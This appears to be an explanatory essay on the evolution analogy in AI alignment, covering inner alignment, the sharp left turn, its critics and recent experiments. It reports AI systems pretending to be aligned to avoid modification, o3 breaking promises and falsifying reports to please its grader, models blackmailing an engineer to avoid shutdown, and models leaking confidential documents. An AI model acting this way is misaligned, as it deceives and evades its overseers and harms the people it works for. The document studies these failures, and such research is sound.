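The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the other way. Suppose a model with one parameter, w, predicts 3w, and the right answer is 12. If w is 2, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 36. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36. With a step size of 0.01, w rises to 2.36, the prediction rises to 7.08 and the squared error falls to about 24. Training repeats this over a huge number of examples and parameters.

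Nothing in this procedure writes the objective into the model as a goal. Two models that behave identically on every training example have the same loss, even if one pursues the objective and the other a proxy for it. The analogy compares the two processes as follows:

| In human evolution | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Fitness | The training objective |
| Ancestral conditions | The training examples and tasks |
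| Human desires | The model's goals, if it has any |
| The modern world | Conditions the model meets in use |
| Using contraception | Skilful behaviour that the objective would score badly |

Yudkowsky's four-part distinction also applies to AI. Training is the cause of a model, its parameters are its shape, and the developers' intention is in their own minds. In this comparison humans take the place of natural selection. Yudkowsky could be glad that people do not aim at fitness, but developers have no such reason to welcome an AI that does not aim at their objective. Critics dispute several rows of the table, especially the comparison between a genome and a model's parameters.

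### The AI lesson before 2019

Yudkowsky connected evolution with AI motives before the 2007 essays, but he first drew a different lesson. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he argued that an AI would not automatically have human drives. A person who is punched in the nose feels an instinctive urge to hit back, but an AI would have no such urge unless something had put it there. He argued the same about selfishness, which he thought selection had added to human minds, so designers would not have to suppress a selfish nature in an AI.

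Yudkowsky thought it unsafe to create an AI by blind selection. He imagined copying a program, mutating the copies at random and keeping the best chess players. With enough computing power, this might produce a superintelligence, which would probably not be friendly to humans. But he expected whatever goals the program started with to collapse into "Win at chess", since winning was the only way to be copied. Selection would produce the goal it tested for, which is nearly the reverse of what he later said about humans. The cases differ partly because the chess program could already represent goals and faced a simple, immediate test, while human ancestors could not represent fitness at all.

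The lesson for AI in the two essays of November 2007 was about which goal to choose, and they do not discuss AI training. According to the summary in *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), people kept proposing an "amazingly simple utility function", a single formula for ranking outcomes, as the way to make AI friendly. Yudkowsky wrote about evolution partly to persuade them that human values are too complicated for this. He came closer to the later argument in *Magical Categories* (August 2008), where he warned that an AI trained to recognise human happiness from pictures of smiling faces might learn a category that also included tiny molecular smiley faces. He based this warning about training on how machines learn categories, not on human evolution.

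### Inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call the training process the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Inner alignment is the problem of making that goal match the training objective, and outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the developers want.

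The paper gives humans as an example of a mesa-optimizer produced by natural selection. It contrasts them with plants, which respond to their surroundings in useful ways without searching for ways to achieve a goal. A trained model could be like either, so the paper also examines which conditions favour a model that searches. From the human case it infers only that a goal-directed model's goal may differ from the training objective, even if the model does well in training.

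The paper also warns that a model that understood its training might behave well to avoid modification, then pursue its own goal later. This danger has no counterpart in human evolution, because no early human could have hidden anything from natural selection in this way. Yudkowsky had described a similar possibility in 2001, when he suggested that an AI whose goals had gone wrong would pretend to be friendly until it was powerful enough to stop.

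Alexander's restatement helped explain these ideas to a wider audience. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he also makes a less familiar argument, based on humans having acquired instincts before planning. If an AI learns reflexes before it learns to plan, the two may conflict, and the AI may suffer from weakness of will as people do. On this view, an early AI with the wrong goals might not pursue them very single-mindedly.

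### The sharp left turn

The next version of the argument added a claim about timing, which relies on the idea that general abilities carry over to new tasks. In a September 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky pointed out that people design cars even though they have no brain region for doing so. He thought that a system trained to drive red cars would similarly be able to drive blue ones, whether or not its developers wanted that.

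Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, relied on many shallow memorised patterns and was "very unlike the way that natural selection built humans". The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed, and thought such differences might allow AI to become more intelligent than humans while being less inclined to pursue goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much different abilities have in common. He expected a more general AI to need deeper problem-solving methods, which would also help it act in the world.

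In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky used human evolution as direct evidence about AI training. He argued that even intensive training on an exact objective does not create a model that represents that objective and keeps pursuing it in new conditions. Selection for fitness, the only such process known to have produced general intelligence, did not have this result in humans. He added that the first solutions a search finds are unlikely to pursue the objective itself, just as drives evolved long before anyone could think about fitness.

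He also argued that the failure may appear late. Human desires continued to promote fitness long after people took up farming, until contraception arrived in a burst of technology too fast for selection to respond to. Developers could therefore see good behaviour from a model for a long time and learn little about how it would behave once it was much more capable.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this possibility the "sharp left turn" in a post of the same year, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalize far beyond its training, but whatever made it behave well will not. He again compares this to humans, who did not adopt fitness as their reason for eating or having sex when they became able to understand it.

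Yudkowsky and Soares expect this asymmetry because experience corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. An engineer with false beliefs about steel builds bridges that fall down, whatever the engineer wants. Nothing comparable pushes a capable mind back toward the objective that produced it. They therefore draw a stronger conclusion than the 2019 paper does: goals that seemed to match the objective will diverge from it as capability grows, and may do so suddenly. Human history is a good example of delayed divergence but a weaker example of sudden divergence, since a change that was sudden by the standards of selection still took many human generations.

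### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on unpredictability. An observer who knew that human ancestors needed energy-rich food might have guessed that their descendants would like sweet things, but would have been unlikely to guess that they would make sucralose, a sweetener with almost no usable energy. Ice cream would also have been hard to foresee, even for someone who knew how sugar and fat had helped those ancestors.

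The book applies this to companies that train AI to be helpful. Training may produce preferences that coincide with helpfulness during training, but that a much more capable AI could satisfy in ways nobody expected. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because these preferences are hard to predict, they would almost certainly not include the survival of humanity. Human desires did drift from fitness in unforeseen ways, but many people still want children, so the evolution analogy alone does not show how much of the original objective an AI would lose. To support the conclusion, the book also argues that very few of the things an AI might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive and well.

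## Objections to the evolution analogy, and the replies

Most critics of the analogy accept that people do not aim at fitness. They deny that much follows from this about AI, either because gradient descent works differently from natural selection or because the human case went better than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

### Two levels of learning

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued since 2022 that the analogy compares the wrong things. Natural selection changes genomes, which build brains that can learn and have built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sugar. A person's values then form over a lifetime and are not contained in the genome. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce the model's behaviour, without this intermediate step.

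Pope objected to the analogy in the discussion under Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He compared natural selection to someone who has to land a plane at a particular airport but can only choose the shape of the fuselage before take-off. Early humans also had no concept of inclusive fitness, so they could not desire it, whereas an AI will probably have some concept of human values while developers are still training it.

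He concludes that a human lifetime of learning is a closer match to AI training, though still not a very informative one. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the usual reading of contraception. People alive today learned their values in the modern world, so in Pope's terms they are a new training run on new data. Their behavior therefore cannot show how a finished system behaves when its surroundings change.

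James Payor replied under Soares's essay that gradient descent is as blind as natural selection to how it gets results. It keeps whatever small changes improve the score, so its results may be tangled in ways that later training does not fix. He suggested that language models might already show this. A model trained only to continue text is hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle, while one that practises this from the start learns it easily. Pope answered that his argument depends on the two levels of learning, not on gradient descent being tidy.

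Pope's point explains why human desires are so far from fitness, and that explanation does not carry over to AI. But it does not answer the argument that two models with different goals can have the same loss, because that argument is about gradient descent and does not depend on biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds that Pope's reading is not very comforting, because if every person is a new training run, then a mind's values depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems.

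### Culture and the sharp left turn

Pope's 2023 essay is mainly about the "sharp left turn" that Soares predicted. Pope thinks humanity rose rapidly because humans began to use culture to pass on some of what they learned. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In other animals, he argues, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. Even if humans pass on only one part in 10,000, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

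AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to release, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to create a learner inside the system whose own objective ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and then let it run unsupervised. He accepts that AI progress could still accelerate quickly if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects this to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

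Mowshowitz objects to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argues that if civilization had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously pursued their genetic fitness throughout, everyone would be less worried about AI, so the actual history must be some evidence for worry. This argument doesn't establish how strong that evidence is. Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's conditions are too strict, because an inner learner could escape control without a billionfold advantage if it were better than the outer process at the tasks that matter. And he sees AIs that help to train their successors as much like people teaching their children, which Pope considers the cause of the human leap.

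The biology is also less settled than Pope's argument requires. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, as when the young imitate their parents. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond the same way whether the monkey performs an action or watches another perform it. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that no earlier species advanced as humans did.

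Something else may have held other species back. Fire made food easier to digest, and symbolic language made cooperation easier. Culture may also have become a second search process that ran across many brains and continued after each of them died. That would make sudden change more likely, since a new search process can find many advantages quickly. Pope could still be right about the cause, because speech conveys far more information than imitation. But his case for dismissing human history as evidence depends on knowing the cause, which is still unknown.

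### Whether fitness was ever a goal

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, thinks the analogy's first premise, that evolution optimized humans for fitness, is wrong. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale variant, and lets the paler moths breed. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures are only a measure of how strong that selection was.

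Sotala argues that natural selection is similar, except that its target keeps changing. Soot from English factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common, and cleaner air later reversed the change. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, but once every plant has a trunk, all of them produce less fruit than the bushes did.

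He also disputes the example of contraception. Parents limited their families long before modern methods, often by killing or abandoning infants. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally want fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. On this view, selection gave people many desires, including one for children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Modern people still have those desires. If so, an AI trained steadily toward one thing might keep to it more reliably than humans kept to fitness.

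One reader replied that the argument does not need a fixed target. When an AI learns a game by playing against copies of itself, a tactic that wins early may lose later, but success is still measured by winning. The moths' colours did not change at random either, since each colour spread when it helped moths survive. The reader added that nobody claims new desires appeared, only that the old ones now have different consequences. Sotala accepted in response that a trained goal may have unintended results in new conditions, but he rejected the stronger claim that human history shows the results will be unrecognisable. His position seems right to me on the biology alone, and the 2025 book's argument depends on the stronger claim.

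Soares anticipated part of this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but does not find this reassuring, because an AI might look at people's confused and conflicting wishes and likewise conclude that they never coherently wanted anything.

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner made a related point about reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a grader scores what a model does and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. He argued that reward is not the optimization target, because a reward strengthens whatever computation came before it and does not place a desire for reward in the model. Many writers had assumed that such training produces a system that wants high scores. Turner's argument agrees with half of the analogy, since people also do not want what evolution selected for. But if the model was never supposed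 to adopt reward as a goal, failing to adopt it is not in itself a fault, and the important question is which behaviour the rewards strengthened.

Turner has since become less confident that models will not seek reward. Language models are exposed to text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen a concept they already have. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or finish the task, but not both.

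### Whether humans count as a success

Jacob Cannell goes further than the other critics and argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the human case is an alignment success. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, there should be ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out, but nobody has found any.

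Readers objected that selection does not push toward a large population, since a gene such as a segregation distorter can spread even as the population shrinks. Cannell answered that the exact measure does not matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. But relative frequency compares gene variants within a species, so it cannot be used to score the species as a whole.

Soares measures success differently, by asking whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Most parents would also still love their children if the children somehow lost their genomes. Ben Pace, commenting on the essay, offered a counterpart to Alexander's sperm bank example, pointing out that a woman could now pay others to carry her eggs, but hardly any try. Another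 reader replied that a woman who did this would face a severe social backlash, and that some people do plan their lives around having descendants.

Birth rates do not settle whether humans are aligned with what evolution selects for. One of Cannell's readers put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, with many rich countries below that level. Selection may eventually correct the decline in birth rates, since people who want more children leave more descendants, but this would take generations. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* said that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, and that calling this "aligned" or "misaligned" is a matter of interpretation.

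Cannell measures human reproductive success against extinction, while Soares measures it against the most that was possible. Which baseline is appropriate for AI depends on how much a partial success would be worth. Soares argues that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good, because small differences between goals grow when a powerful system pursues them to extremes. Human history provides no test of that claim because no human has had that much power.

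### Testing and correction

Natural selection could not detect or correct people's use of contraception, whereas developers can watch a model, find a fault and retrain it. Boudry and Friederich therefore prefer to compare AI development to dog breeding. Pope makes the same point about supervision. A reader of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* quoted his advice, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", and noted that it assumes the developers are trying to build a safe system.

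In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, one complains that the other refuses to accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan, even though engineers train systems for very specific tasks all the time. Pope adds that methods for making models behave well have generally kept working as developers improved how they build models. He lists eight such methods and eleven technical advances, and expects no method to conflict badly with any advance, though he recommends testing the combinations.

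Yudkowsky and Soares answer with their argument about timing, that good behaviour under test may last only until the system becomes much more capable. Mowshowitz thinks that relying on experiments with today's models assumes the point in dispute. But if no amount of good behaviour in weaker models counts as evidence about stronger ones, then bad behaviour in weaker models should not count for much either. A better reply is that a language model, unlike a dog being bred, may be able to work out what it is being selected for and adjust its behaviour accordingly, which could limit what developers can see.

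### Models that follow the grader

A model that wants the grader's approval behaves just like a model that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They generated thousands of fictitious memos, articles and manuals in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or the company's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The gap between the copies shows whom the model follows:

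gap = R(grader wants f, other party does not) − R(other party wants f, grader does not)

Here R is how often the model does f, which might be as trivial as using single quotation marks in code. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model behaves, so the model has no example to imitate. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders. It identified the right party in most cases, but did worse with the model trained to please users.

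They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or finish the task:

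| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the company's leaders and the grader wanted opposite things. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. Training that rewards cheating had a comparable effect on other models. In one coding test, it raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

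The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fictitious documents may have changed the models in other ways. Even so, the result weakens any hope that gradient descent will instil the intended goal just because it acts on the model directly. It also counts against a strong reading of Turner's claim. It does not meet his test, because Højmark and colleagues include models that seek the grader's approval as a means to something else, and because following a grader's preferences is different from choosing reward over a finished task.

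The result is awkward for the analogy because the late version of o3 followed something close to the measure that shaped it, whereas humans did not come to aim at theirs. In this respect, o3 was more like the chess program that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, whose goals would reduce to winning, than like people using contraception. Developers still have a problem, because the grader sometimes rewards things they don't want.

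The result weakens the comparison with breeding most. More varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one with the intended goal. Some models also recognised the researchers' setup as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

### How far alignment training carries over

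Other experiments test whether good behaviour spreads beyond the cases that developers train on. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. One of their methods used conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These conversations are quite different from the test dilemmas, which the AI faces itself, but training on them reduced its misbehaviour in the test to about zero.

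According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test. In another comparison, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning behind them reduced it to 3%. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic's own summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas the earlier Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

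This supports Pope and Sotala, because behaviour that developers trained in one setting carried over to another. It also supports the comparison with breeding, since developers found a fault and corrected it. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the failure in systems far more capable than these. A perfect score also doesn't rule out that a model behaves well because it expects a grader to check.

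Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a less favourable assessment in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly. A study from the previous month, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), found mixed results. The researchers trained small models on example responses to give them a character, then used reinforcement learning based on written rules. None of the models became severely misaligned on a standard set of questions, but milder misalignment appeared in 15.0% to 40.5% of answers, depending on the kind of rules, compared with 1.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Some of the flagged answers were only politically sensitive, so the rates may overstate the harm. In one fictional dilemma, two of the trained models sent confidential documents to an outside address, which gpt-oss-20b declined to do.

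Developers can now automate some of this correction. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, with encouraging results. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. It was during this kind of training that o3 came to follow its grader.
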